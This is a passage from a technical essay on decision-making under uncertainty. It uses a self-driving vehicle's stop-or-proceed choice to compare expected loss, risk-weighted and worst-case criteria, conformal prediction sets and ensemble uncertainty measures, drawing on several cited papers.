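Once p is known to be 0.0005, only risk avoidance can still justify stopping, as CVaR did after the longer test. In Buchak's theory of risk, the decision-maker starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function is the cube of the probability, the weighted loss from proceeding is 1,000 × (1 − 0.9995³), or about 1.5. This is more than the loss of 1 from stopping, so the vehicle should stop. With the square,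 the weighted loss is just below 1, so proceeding is barely better. With the probability itself, it is the expected loss, 0.5.

In a single choice between proceeding and stopping, an averager can get almost the same effect as cubing the probability by raising the loss from a collision to 3,000 stops. With several possible outcomes, the two methods can differ because the extra weight that cubing gives an outcome depends on how it ranks among the others. Risk avoidance of this kind also violates the sure-thing principle.

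Buchak argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle and for John Rawls's difference principle, which judges social arrangements by how the worst-off fare. Risk avoidance identifies the ethical facts that should matter to people who hold these views. Similarly, an engineer who wants the vehicle to stop because collisions kill people should not justify stopping by the width of a confidence interval, since a longer test would narrow the interval and remove that reason.

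### The edge of the set and the gains it ignores

One objection to the worst-case rule is that the decision depends on where someone draws the boundary of the set. For the original test, the 99%, 95% and 90% intervals for p all end above 0.001, so the vehicle should stop. With the 80% interval, which ends at about 0.0009, it should proceed. Defenders can reply that averaging also requires judgement, because someone has to choose a prior. That reply is weak after 10,000 approaches, because the usual priors all give estimates between 0.0005 and 0.0006, well below the threshold. It is much stronger for the 200 approaches in snow, where the choice of prior changed the decision.

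Following the rule can also mean giving up likely gains. The vehicle would stop if p could be just above 0.001, even with strong evidence that p is much lower. When the safe action has a real downside, this is a good reason to prefer minimax regret or Halpern and Leung's weighted version of it.

### Changing plans and refusing information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* that Ellsberg's choices stop looking reasonable once a second decision follows the first. Suppose someone applies the worst-case rule to the urn with 120 balls and prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". They then learn that the ball is not yellow and may choose again between black and red. Updating every distribution in the set puts the chance of black between one third and 1. The lowest expected prize is now 3.33 for a bet on black and 0 for a bet on red, so they switch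 to black. Since a yellow ball would have won anyway, they have ended up with "black or yellow", the bet they rejected at the start.

Such a person can lose money for certain. Suppose they can take the bet "black or yellow" for free, or pay a small fee for a bet that wins on yellow and lets them choose between red and black if the ball is not yellow. They pay the fee because they plan to choose red. If the ball is not yellow, they switch to black, so they end up with the free bet's payoff minus the fee, whatever the colour of the ball.

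Under the worst-case rule, someone who foresees the switch would pay up to 3.33 to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow. Someone who resolves to stick to the original plan avoids both problems but becomes sensitive to sunk costs. Suppose they can pay a fee in advance to make yellow a winning colour, and will choose between red and black if the ball is not yellow. If the fee is 3, they pay it and plan to choose red. If it is 4, they decline and plan to choose black. Once they know that the ball is not yellow, the two cases differ only in money already spent, but they bet differently.

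The vehicle can have the same problem. After a million approaches, the highest plausible p is 0.00056 and the worst-case rule lets it proceed. Suppose the engineers add a sensor that shows A on half of the approaches and B on the other half, and nobody has tested how the readings relate to obstacles. All the missed obstacles might come with A, or all with B, so p could be as high as 0.00112 after either reading, and the rule makes the vehicle stop. Statisticians call this effect dilation. If the engineers apply the rule separately to each approach, they would do better to disconnect the sensor. An averager with no reason to think either reading more dangerous keeps the estimate at 0.0005 and proceeds.

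### Commitment as a reply

Siniscalchi agrees that choosing an option that is certain to be worse is irrational, but defends refusing information as a trade-off between information and commitment. If people can commit to a plan in advance, information cannot hurt them, because they can plan to ignore it. In one of his examples, the available bets are "black or yellow" and "red". Without information, the highest worst-case expected prize is 3.33. Someone who will learn whether the ball is yellow, and can commit, plans to bet on "red" if it is not and on "black or yellow" if it is. This plan wins on both red and yellow, so the worst-case expected prize rises to 6.67. Without commitment, they would choose "black or yellow" in both cases, and it would fall back to 3.33.

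Siniscalchi concludes that a theory can fully keep only two of three things: consequentialism, dynamic consistency and the freedom to represent any attitude to ambiguity. Al-Najjar and Weinstein see less merit in commitment under ambiguity. They think a smoker can reasonably throw away cigarettes because the urge to smoke is physical, whereas a person can simply revise a model of uncertainty because it is a mental construct.

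This dispute matters less for engineers, who can commit to a policy in software. Before deployment, they can compare whole policies, find that "proceed on either reading" has a worst-case risk of only 0.56, and program the vehicle to follow it. This means giving up consequentialism, because on each approach the vehicle does something that a new worst-case calculation for that approach would rule out.

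Al-Najjar and Weinstein also discuss a remedy from the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, which restricts the set of distributions so that information cannot reverse a plan. If the set allows one distribution after reading A and another after reading B, it must also contain their combination. For the vehicle, the set would have to include a p of 0.00112 whether the reading is A or B, and therefore overall. The vehicle would then stop even without the sensor. Its decisions would be consistent, but only because the set would include a miss rate that a million approaches had ruled out.

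Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, replies that many of the objections do not apply to several newer models of ambiguity. That may be enough to defend the wider theory, but engineers who use the plain worst-case rule still face the problem shown in the sensor example.

### Caution without a taste for pessimism

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that treating ambiguity aversion as a taste does not explain why it would be rational. Nehring argues that imprecise beliefs can still justify caution, and gives a version of Pascal's wager with many jealous gods. These are the payoffs:

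| | The chosen god exists | A rival god exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow one faith | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Live a secular life | −10 | −10 | 0 |

If there are m faiths and no evidence favours any of them, choosing one is no better than choosing at random, even though each offers a large gain if its god exists. If some god exists, a random choice has an expected payoff of −11 + 20/m, which is below −10 when there are more than 20 faiths. A secular life is then better whether or not a god exists. This argument depends on the whole range of options, not on pessimism about probabilities. Nehring accepts that robust choices can therefore violate the usual consistency requirements when the options change.

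### When someone else can change the odds

Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that the choices people make in Ellsberg's experiment come from misapplying a sensible habit. In daily life, the person who offers a bet often knows more about the odds or can influence them, so it makes sense to be suspicious, as when buying a used car. Nobody can alter the urn in the experiment, so suspicion there is a mistake.

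In an experiment by the economist Yoram Halevy, about 80% of participants were averse to ambiguity. Halevy also tested whether they could combine the probabilities of a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries. Of those who did this correctly, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of the others were averse to it. This fits the idea that ambiguity aversion is a mistake, although people who are good at probability may also have learnt that they are supposed to maximise expected payoffs. The experiment is weak evidence about engineers, who can work out the probabilities and may still choose to be cautious.

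The distinction between nature and an opponent is more useful in practice. Fog does not respond to a vehicle's weaknesses, but someone who wants to cause a crash would look for obstacles that the camera misses, which would make past frequencies a poor guide. Planning for the worst such a person could do is sensible even by Al-Najjar and Weinstein's standards.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) accept in *Rejoinder*, their reply to critics, that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. The method therefore gives no guidance on which beliefs to use when averaging in cases like the 200 approaches in snow.

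### Who should choose

The person who builds a model often does not know how cautious its users want to be. *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (Singh, Chau and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an engineer who uses data from European hospitals to train a model for doctors who may work elsewhere. The doctors know more than the engineer does about their patients and about which risks are acceptable. The vehicle's builder could report the interval for p and let the operator apply any criterion to it, but that is not enough when the attitude to risk affects what the model learns, such as which image features it relies on.

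Singh and colleagues therefore make the attitude to risk an input to the model, a number λ. The builder trains one model for every value of λ between 0 and 1, and the user picks the value when using it. The model has an expected loss in each group of training data, such as each hospital, and λ sets the level of the CVaR across these losses. At λ = 0 the aim is a low average loss over the groups, and at λ = 1 it is a low loss in the worst group.

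A change to the model that helps at one value of λ can hurt at another, so at each step the training algorithm finds the mix of λ values whose combined gradient is smallest. A small enough step based on that gradient does not make the objective worse at any λ. Singh and colleagues do not fix the mix in advance, because even a uniform mix would be a precise assumption about the users. They also prove that any mix covering the whole range would work if the model were flexible enough to be optimal at every λ, so the choice of mix matters mainly for more limited models.

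They tested the method on simulated data with 250 training groups and 250 test groups. In roughly half of the groups y rises with x, and in the rest it falls, so no single line fits them all. They also predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather, training on the four seasons of one year and testing on those of the next. The table shows each model's maximum regret, which is the largest gap between its CVaR and the best model's CVaR at the same λ, over all values of λ.

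| Training | Simulated data | Bike rentals |
|---|---|---|
| For the average group | 6.18 | 4.81 |
| For the worst group | 2.01 | 0.66 |
| Singh and colleagues' method | 0.87 | 0.42 |

Some of the gain comes from having λ as an input. In a separate comparison on simulated data, a model with this input and a uniform mix had a maximum regret of 0.94, compared with 0.56 for the full method. On the bike data, however, the uniform mix scored 0.72, no better than training for the worst group. Maximum regret is also a cautious measure, since it depends only on the worst-served user. On the simulated data, a model trained for one particular λ worked best for users who wanted that λ. A builder who knows that nearly all users want a low average loss has less reason to train for the whole range of λ.

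Another test used images of coloured digits, and the task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour also predicts the answer, but its relation to the answer differs between groups and is similar in most of the training groups. The table shows accuracy on three test groups. V-REx is a method for finding patterns that hold in every group.

| Method | Colour works as in most training data | Colour is uninformative | Colour works the opposite way |
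|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case training | 96.1% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Group DRO | 54.1% | 64.5% | 75.5% |
| V-REx | 72.7% | 69.5% | 68.5% |
| Singh and colleagues' method | 95.8% | 69.5% | 70.3% |

The last row uses a λ that suits each test group (0 for the first and close to 1 for the other two), whereas the other methods were not adjusted to each group. A user who chose 0 and then encountered the opposite colours would probably get much lower accuracy than 70.3%. The results therefore show how well the method works for someone who already knows roughly which conditions to expect.

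Singh and colleagues acknowledge that users may find it hard to state their attitude to risk, and that training for the whole range takes more computation. Another difficulty is that λ combines Buchak's two kinds of caution. A doctor might choose a high λ out of a strong aversion to bad outcomes, or because nobody knows how the new hospital compares with the old ones. In the vehicle case, pedestrians bear much of the risk, which is a reason for a regulator to limit how low the owner can set λ.

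### When each argument is strongest

The argument for averaging is strongest when the same decision recurs many times, there is plenty of data from the conditions of use, and nobody is trying to make the model fail. Because losses add up over many decisions, a fleet that proceeds when p is 0.0005 can expect about half the total loss of one that always stops. This assumes that the table of losses reflects how bad a collision is.

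Ambiguity aversion is easiest to justify when any precise probability would be invented, as in the first snow, or when an opponent can choose the conditions. The case is stronger if there is also a safe alternative with a small loss. In the snow, stopping has a loss of 1, while proceeding could have an expected loss of about 26. The case is weaker if stopping is also dangerous, for example on a motorway where another car might hit the vehicle from behind. Both actions then have a bad worst case, and the rule may favour one of them only because of which probabilities someone chose to include in the set.

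The case for avoiding risk does not depend on how much data there is. Engineers can check whether avoiding risk is their real reason for stopping the vehicle by asking whether they would still stop it if they knew that p was 0.0005. If they would, they should raise the loss for a collision or adopt a tail criterion such as CVaR.

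## Derive the uncertainty measure from the criterion

The engineers' criterion and table of losses together determine an uncertainty measure, so they do not need to choose one separately. If they start from a standard measure such as entropy instead, they still need the losses to decide how high it may go before the vehicle stops.

### The expected loss of the best action

Someone who minimises expected loss can measure uncertainty as the loss they still expect after choosing the best action:

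h(P) = the smallest R(a, P) over all available actions a

The idea comes from the statisticians Morris DeGroot (1962) and Philip Dawid (1998), and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* applies it to machine learning. For the vehicle, h is the smaller of 1,000 × p and 1. It is 0.5 when p is 0.0005 and 1 when p is 0.0014. It never exceeds 1, because the vehicle can always stop.

The measure also equals 1 when an obstacle is certain, though nothing is then uncertain, because a stop has a loss of 1 even when stopping is right. The engineers can remove this unavoidable loss by subtracting the smallest loss in each column of the table. Proceeding then has a loss of 0 on a clear road and 999 if there is an obstacle, while stopping has losses of 1 and 0. The best action for each value of p stays the same, and h becomes the smaller of 999 × p and 1 − p. This version is zero when the truth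 is certain and highest when p is 0.001, where the two actions are equally good.

### Variance and entropy as special cases

Two familiar measures of uncertainty come from applying the definition of h to two common losses. Suppose first that the action is a guess a at a number y, and the loss is the squared error. For any guess,

the average of (a − y)² = the variance of y + (a − the mean of y)²

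The last term is zero when the guess is the mean, so the smallest expected loss is the variance.

Now suppose that the action is a whole probability prediction q, and the loss is the log-loss, −log q(y). If the true distribution is P,

the average of −log q(y) = −Σ P(y) log P(y) + the KL divergence of P from q

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals P. The best prediction is therefore P itself, and the smallest expected loss is the first term, the Shannon entropy of P. The table applies four losses to the vehicle's two outcomes, with an obstacle counted as 1 and a clear road as 0. Entropy is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

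| Loss | Best action | Uncertainty measure | p = 0.0005 | p = 0.0014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Guess the mean | Variance | 0.0005 | 0.0014 |
| Log-loss | Report the probabilities | Shannon entropy | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| 0–1 loss | Guess the likeliest label | Probability of the other labels | 0.0005 | 0.0014 |
| The vehicle's losses | Proceed or stop | The smaller of 1,000 × p and 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

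The highest possible entropy for two outcomes is 0.69, so both entropies look like near-certainty, but the vehicle should proceed in one case and stop in the other. Engineers could set an entropy threshold of 0.0079, which corresponds to p = 0.001, but they would have to calculate it from the losses. The threshold would also fail for high values of p, because entropy is the same at 0.9999 as at 0.0001.

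With more than two outcomes, no entropy threshold works. Suppose the model gives a 50% probability that an object in the road is a leaf and 50% that it is a plastic bag. The entropy is 0.69, but the vehicle can drive over either, so the decision-based measure is zero. A road that is 99.86% likely to be clear has a much lower entropy but a much higher expected loss.

Bickford Smith and colleagues conclude that two people with different losses may need different uncertainty measures. Shannon entropy is the right measure for someone whose loss is the log-loss, such as an engineer who wants to compress data into the shortest average code.

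### What more information would be worth

For an averager, the value of information is the expected reduction in h. This is never negative, because h is a concave function of the probabilities. On the route with 5% night driving, knowing whether it is night lowers the vehicle's expected loss from 0.5 to 0.43, so that information is worth 0.07 per approach.

Bickford Smith and colleagues split h into a reducible part, which is the expected reduction from unlimited new data, and an irreducible remainder. The split depends on how the new data are gathered. Suppose the engineers' beliefs about p after the original test follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 0.0005 and the spread that five misses imply. They then put the chance that p exceeds 0.001 at about 3%. Learning p exactly would lower their expected loss only from 0.5 to about 0.496, since they would probably let the vehicle proceed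 anyway. By this measure, a sensor that detects darkness is worth far more than a longer test of the same kind.

Machine-learning researchers often split Shannon entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts by comparing the predictions of several plausible models. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that the epistemic part only estimates how much uncertainty further data would resolve, and that this estimate can be far off when there is little data.

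### Why calibrated probabilities suffice for averaging

A calibrated model is enough for an averager, even if its probabilities are not exact for every input. Simeone (2026) gives a short proof in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*. The proof groups together all inputs for which the model gives the same probabilities. Calibration means that the outcomes in each group occur with those frequencies. An action's expected loss under the model is therefore its true average loss in the group, so the action with the lowest expected loss is the best one for the group. No other rule that uses only the model's probabilities can have a lower average loss. This holds for any table of losses, so users with different losses can all rely on the same calibrated model.

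The proof doesn't cover how informative the reports are. If 5% of approaches are at night, a model that reports p = 0.0005 on every approach is calibrated, and so is one that reports 0.0004 by day and 0.0024 at night. The vehicle's risk is 0.5 with the first model and 0.43 with the second.

A shift can also make a calibrated model miscalibrated. If the share of night driving rises to 40%, the true overall rate becomes 0.0012. The model that always outputs 0.0005 is then badly calibrated, and a vehicle that relies on it has a risk of 1.2. The model that separates day from night remains calibrated because the rates within each group have not changed, and a vehicle that relies on it has a risk of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64.

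For the same reason, a low h is not evidence that a model deserves trust. In the earlier example, where the model put p at 0.0001 and the true value was 0.002, h would be only 0.1. The true expected loss is 2, of which 1 is unavoidable and 1 comes from the wrong probability. Only outside data can reveal this error, so Bickford Smith and colleagues insist on testing models against real outcomes.

### The worst case as a game

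A decision-maker who works with a set U of distributions needs one measure of uncertainty for the whole set. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, derive it from a game against an imaginary opponent called Nature. The decision-maker picks an action a, Nature picks a distribution P from U, and the decision-maker's loss is R(a, P).

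The result can depend on who commits first. If Nature does, the decision-maker responds with the best action for P and loses h(P), so Nature picks the distribution with the largest h. Grünwald and Dawid call h the generalised entropy. If the decision-maker commits first, Nature responds with the worst distribution for that action, so the decision-maker picks the action with the smallest worst-case risk. Committing first is never an advantage, and therefore

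the largest h(P) over all P in U ≤ the smallest W(a, U) over all actions a

A saddle point is a pair, an action a\* and a distribution P\*, from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice. If there is one, the two sides of the inequality are equal. For every P in U,

h(P) ≤ R(a\*, P) ≤ R(a\*, P\*) = h(P\*)

so P\* has the greatest generalised entropy in the set. For every action a,

W(a, U) ≥ R(a, P\*) ≥ R(a\*, P\*) = W(a\*, U)

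so a\* has the smallest worst-case risk. The action that minimises worst-case expected loss is therefore a best action against the distribution with the greatest generalised entropy. That entropy is the matching measure of uncertainty for the set.

A saddle point exists if there are finitely many outcomes and actions, the losses are bounded, the decision-maker may randomize over actions, and U contains its boundary and all mixtures of its members. Under further conditions, Grünwald and Dawid prove similar results for infinitely many outcomes and for unbounded losses such as the log-loss.

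The vehicle's 99% interval for p, from 0.0001 to 0.0014, meets the simple conditions. The largest value of h over the interval is 1, and stopping has a worst-case risk of 1. The measure for the whole interval is therefore 1, although it is only 0.5 at the estimate.

Every p from 0.001 to 0.0014 gives this largest value. If the engineers pick 0.001, proceeding is also a best action against it, but proceeding has a worst-case risk of 1.4 over the interval. They must therefore check the action as well as the distribution. Grünwald and Dawid give a more extreme example with two labels, the 0–1 loss and no information about the probabilities. The 50/50 distribution has the greatest entropy, and every way of guessing is a best action against it. But always guessing the same label has a worst-case error of 100%, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

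That example requires a random choice, so Simeone points out that robust decisions can conflict with a wish for consistent behaviour. This conflict doesn't arise for the vehicle under worst-case expected loss, because stopping has a risk of 1 whatever p is, and proceeding with some probability would only raise the largest risk.

### The most uncertain distribution depends on the loss

Many scientists use the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the distribution with the greatest Shannon entropy among those that fit the known facts. The game gives a possible reason for this choice, but only when the loss is the log-loss. Suppose a quantity can be −1, 0 or 1, and we know only that its average is 0.5. Formulas from Grünwald and Dawid give a different most uncertain distribution for each of three losses.

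| Loss | Probability of −1 | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 12% | 27% | 62% |
| Brier score | 8% | 33% | 58% |
| 0–1 loss | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Someone who used the first distribution for a decision with the 0–1 loss would guess 1 every time. That guess would be wrong 25% of the time if the true probabilities were 25%, 0% and 75%, and half the time if they were 0%, 50% and 50%. No rule can guarantee an error rate below 50%, so using the wrong entropy happens to do no harm here. For the vehicle, whose losses are much less even, someone who maximized Shannon entropy would also choose the top of the interval, 0.0014, and stop. But they couldn't tell from the entropy of 0.011 that stopping was right.

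Grünwald and Dawid recommend neither maximum entropy nor worst-case planning. They warn that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating and that their generalised version has the same problem. The sensor that made the vehicle stop on either reading is an example of how information can change worst-case decisions in ways it would not change decisions based on average risk.

### How large the set has to be

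The worst-case risk is a useful guarantee only if the uncertainty set probably contains the true distribution. If the set contains it, the true expected loss of an action cannot exceed the largest expected loss over the set. So if the set contains the true distribution with a probability of at least 99%, the true expected loss of the chosen action exceeds its worst-case risk at most 1% of the time. Simeone compares the worst-case risk with the average loss in the data, which underestimates the true expected loss about half the time in large samples.

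Simeone gives a general recipe for such a set when there are k possible outcomes and n i.i.d. cases. It contains every distribution within a total variation distance r of the observed frequencies, where δ is the permitted probability of missing the truth:

r = √((k log 2 + log(1/δ)) / (2n))

For two outcomes, total variation distance is the difference in p. With 10,000 approaches and δ at 1%, r is 0.017, so p could be as high as 0.018 and proceeding would have a worst-case risk of about 18, compared with 1.4 using the interval designed for rare events. To bring the top of the set below 0.001 at the same miss rate, the engineers would need about 12 million approaches with the general recipe and 26,000 with the interval. A valid set can therefore be too wide to be useful for rare harm if its width does not shrink for rare outcomes.

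### Regret measures only what the decision-maker does not know

Grünwald and Dawid also analyse the game in which regret replaces loss. The regret of an action is R(a, P) − h(P), and the matching uncertainty measure is the lowest maximum regret over U that any action can achieve. For the vehicle's interval, this is 0.4, achieved by proceeding. If the vehicle may choose at random, proceeding on 69% of approaches lowers the maximum regret to 0.28, which occurs at both ends of the interval.

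The second figure, the smallest worst-case regret, is also the most that anyone could gain, on average, from learning which distribution in the set is correct. Suppose p is 0.0014 with a probability of 69% and 0.0001 otherwise, so that it averages 0.001. Before learning which value is true, the decision-maker has an h of 1. Afterwards, h averages 0.69 × 1 + 0.31 × 0.1 = 0.72. The difference is again 0.28.

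Regret therefore measures only epistemic uncertainty. It is zero if the set contains a single distribution, however dangerous the road is. After the test of a million approaches, regret is also zero, but the worst-case measure is still 0.56 because it includes collisions that better knowledge of p would not prevent.

### Prediction sets and value at risk

A prediction set lists the answers that are plausible enough, without their probabilities. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is the right kind of information for someone who minimises value at risk (VaR), the loss that an action exceeds with probability at most τ.

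Simeone gives a short proof for a single input. Take any set C that contains the true answer with a probability of at least 1 − τ. An action's loss can exceed its largest loss within C only if the truth lies outside C, so its VaR is no higher than that largest loss. Conversely, let C contain every answer for which the loss is at most the VaR. By the definition of VaR, this set has a probability of at least 1 − τ, and no loss within it exceeds the VaR. Therefore

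VaR(a, τ) = the smallest, over all sets C with probability at least 1 − τ, of the largest ℓ(a, y) for y in C

Minimising both sides over the actions shows that the best action for VaR is the one with the smallest worst loss within a well-chosen set. Kiyani and colleagues state this in terms of utility, where higher is better, and call it the max-min rule. Given that set, the decision-maker can discard the probabilities and still find the best action for VaR. But the best set depends on the losses, so a set designed for one purpose may be poor for another.

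Kiyani and colleagues also consider someone who is given a set and knows only how often such sets contain the truth. If τ is below one half, the max-min rule gives that person the best guarantee over all distributions that fit what they know. Under any other rule, all the probability could fall on the answer in the set that is worst for the chosen action.

For the vehicle, the prediction set containing only "clear" has a probability of 99.95% if p is 0.0005 and 99.86% if p is 0.0014. Both exceed 99%, so a set at a customary level such as 95% or 99% need not include an obstacle in either case, and the vehicle proceeds. Proceeding is correct for VaR at the 1% level, which does not depend on how bad a collision is. If the engineers set τ to 0.1%, the set has to include an obstacle exactly when p exceeds 0.001, so the vehicle stops exactly when an averager would stop it.

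### Risk-Averse Calibration

Conformal methods guarantee coverage only on average over inputs, so Kiyani and colleagues restate the problem. For each input x, the decision-maker chooses an action and promises a level of utility. The aim is to maximize the average promise while keeping promises with probability at least 1 − α, where α plays the role of τ. They prove that prediction sets with the max-min rule are optimal for this problem too.

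Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), has to decide how much coverage each input should get. It first uses a model's probabilities to calculate θ(x, t), the highest utility that some action reaches with a probability of at least t. It then gives each input the coverage t that maximises

θ(x, t) + β × t

RAC uses the same β for every input. A higher β increases coverage but lowers the guaranteed utility, so RAC uses held-out labelled cases to find the smallest β that gives enough coverage. The search must also include the new case, whose answer is unknown, so RAC repeats it with each possible answer and keeps the answers that fall within the sets they produce.

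Like other conformal guarantees, this one requires exchangeable data but not an accurate model, although a better model allows higher promises.

Averaging coverage over inputs also allows failures to concentrate on a few of them. If 5% of approaches are at night, always giving the set "clear" has 99.95% coverage, which meets a target of 99.9% even though proceeding at night has an expected loss of 2.4. RAC can make this worse, because it gives less coverage to inputs for which protection would reduce utility the most. Kiyani and colleagues explain how to require separate coverage for groups such as night driving, but the engineers then have to specify the groups.

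### Chest X-rays

Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on a public collection of chest X-rays in four categories. They trained a neural network on 70% of the images, calibrated on 10% and tested on the rest. The table shows the utility of each action.

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
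| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose the model gives a patient a 90% chance of being normal and a 10% chance of COVID-19. Taking no action has an expected utility of 9, compared with 4.4 for more tests, so a doctor who maximizes expected utility takes no action. If the prediction set contains both conditions, the worst utility is 0 for no action, 2 for antibiotics or quarantine and 4 for more tests, so a doctor who follows the max-min rule orders more tests.

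In the experiment, a calibrated model combined with the averager's rule had the highest average utility, but it took no action for over 60% of patients with COVID-19. RAC with α at 2% reduced this share to below 10%, with average utility less than 5% lower. RAC also had higher average utility than the max-min rule applied to three other kinds of conformal prediction set, so the design of the set matters as well as its coverage.

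An averager could object that the high rate of missed patients comes from the utility table. With these utilities, more tests are better than no action only if the chance of COVID-19, as opposed to a normal scan, exceeds 43%. If missing a patient with COVID-19 had a utility of −100 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to about 5%. The experiment therefore shows that RAC avoids severe mistakes that are scored as fairly mild in the table, but not that a doctor who had put the full harm into the table would need RAC.

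A second experiment, on film recommendations, had a less favourable trade-off. RAC with α at 5% made 75% fewer recommendations of films that the user would rate 1 or 2 out of 5, but average utility fell by 15%.

### When a person reads the set

The optimality proof assumes that the user follows the max-min rule. Engineers can program a vehicle to do so, but a doctor may use the prediction set differently. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a set does not show which of its members are more likely. Someone who wants to minimise expected loss therefore has no single best way to use the set, whereas they could use calibrated probabilities directly to calculate expected loss.

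They illustrate this with three conditions, A, B and C, whose usual frequencies are one half, one third and one sixth. A 95% prediction set contains B and C. One user might divide the 95% in proportion to the usual frequencies, which gives B about 63%, C about 32% and A 5%. Another might give B and C even odds and ignore A. A cautious user would disregard the probabilities and choose the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. The first user is also mistaken, because 95% is the coverage over many sets and need not be the probability that this set contains the true condition.

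Hullman and colleagues report that applied papers sometimes mistakenly describe conformal sets as personalised measures of uncertainty. Coverage can be well above the target for some kinds of patient and well below it for others.

Users may also have information that the model lacks. A doctor who has examined the patient could have good reason to consider a condition outside the set. Calibrated probabilities have the same problem, since they are calibrated only for the information the model had. Sets can still help people by narrowing the options. In one study that Hullman and colleagues cite, people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from a prediction set. But this result does not show that they used the set in the way the proof requires.

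### Tail averages need the probabilities that sets leave out

Someone who minimises CVaR cannot rely on a prediction set, because it omits the rare outcomes that determine the tail average. Proceeding has a VaR of 0 but a CVaR of 50 at the 1% level. Simeone interprets the gap between the two as how much worse than promised the result will be, on average, in the worst 1% of cases.

The matching measure is the smallest CVaR that any action achieves. CVaR is also a worst-case risk over a set of reweighted distributions, so the game applies here too. With τ at 1%, the largest h over these distributions is 1, which is also the CVaR of stopping. To calculate this measure, the engineers need accurate probabilities for the severe outcomes, which usually have the least data.

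A credal set does not replace this measure. According to *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, the usual decision rules for credal sets still average over outcomes, so they may accept a risk that is severe and well understood. A decision-maker who wants to reject such risks needs a tail criterion as well as the set.

### Measures that ignore the losses

Researchers also use several measures of a credal set that do not refer to a decision. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes the highest Shannon entropy in the set, which is 0.011 nats for the vehicle's interval. It also describes the generalised Hartley measure, which reflects how much probability the set leaves unassigned between outcomes and is 0.0013 bits for the vehicle.

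*Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) proposes measuring epistemic uncertainty as half the largest distance between two members of the set. With total variation distance, this is 0.00065 for the vehicle. An interval of the same width that lay entirely below 0.001 would get the same score, although the engineers would then know that proceeding was best.

To measure total uncertainty, the paper finds, for each label, the largest distance from any distribution in the set to certainty about that label, then takes the smallest of these distances. With total variation distance, this is the lowest worst-case error rate of any fixed guess, which is 0.0014 for the vehicle. The measure therefore matches a worst-case criterion, but for the 0–1 loss, which counts a missed obstacle and a false alarm as equally bad.

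### From criterion to measure

The table extends Simeone's scheme, which matches each aim with the information it requires, by adding regret and the measures that do not use the losses. The vehicle's values come from the original test of 10,000 approaches. "Proved" means a proof links the measure to the best action under the criterion, if the probabilities or sets are correct. "Practice" means people use the measure without such a link to the vehicle's losses.

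| Criterion | Information required | Uncertainty measure | Value for the vehicle | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Calibrated probabilities | Smallest expected loss | 0.5 | Proved |
| VaR, worst 1% | A 99% prediction set built for the losses | Smallest worst loss within the set | 0 | Proved |
| CVaR, worst 1% | Accurate probabilities of severe outcomes | Smallest CVaR | 1 | Proved |
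| Worst-case expected loss | A set that contains the true distribution | Greatest generalised entropy in the set | 1 | Proved |
| Minimax regret | A set that contains the true distribution | Smallest worst-case regret | 0.4, or 0.28 with random choice | Proved |
| None stated | One probability prediction | Shannon entropy | 0.004 nats | Practice; proved for log-loss |
| None stated | A credal set | Highest Shannon entropy in the set | 0.011 nats | Practice; proved for worst-case log-loss |
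| None stated | A credal set | Half the largest distance within the set | 0.00065 | Practice |

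## Estimate the measure and test it on shifted data

So far the vehicle's uncertainty has come from a single count, 5 missed obstacles in 10,000 approaches, which describes clear reports as a whole. To treat images differently, the vehicle needs a value for each image, which the engineers can't get by counting. They have to get it from the model, then check whether it still leads to good decisions on unfamiliar roads.

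### Ensembles and mutual information

The most common method is to train an ensemble of networks on the same data from different random starting points and average their predictions. The networks serve as a rough sample from the Bayesian posterior over networks. Other approximations take less compute because they need only one trained network. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units in the network on each run, and a Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the trained weights.

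Suppose member m predicts the distribution θₘ and the average prediction is θ̄. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, give the usual split of the entropy:

entropy of θ̄ = the average entropy of the θₘ + the average KL divergence of θₘ from θ̄

The left side is total uncertainty, and the first term on the right, the average entropy, is the aleatoric part. The last term, the mutual information, is the epistemic part. Engineers compute it by subtracting the average entropy from the total, and it is zero when all members give the same probabilities.

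The same split works for other losses. Total uncertainty is the expected loss of the best action under θ̄, and the aleatoric part is the loss that would remain, on average, if we knew which member was right. Suppose that for one image, five members predict probabilities of a missed obstacle of 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0002, 0.0005 and 0.0035, which average 0.0009.

| Loss | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
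|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 0.0072 | 0.0065 | 0.0007 |
| Brier score | 0.0018 | 0.0018 | 0.000003 |
| 0–1 loss | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0 |
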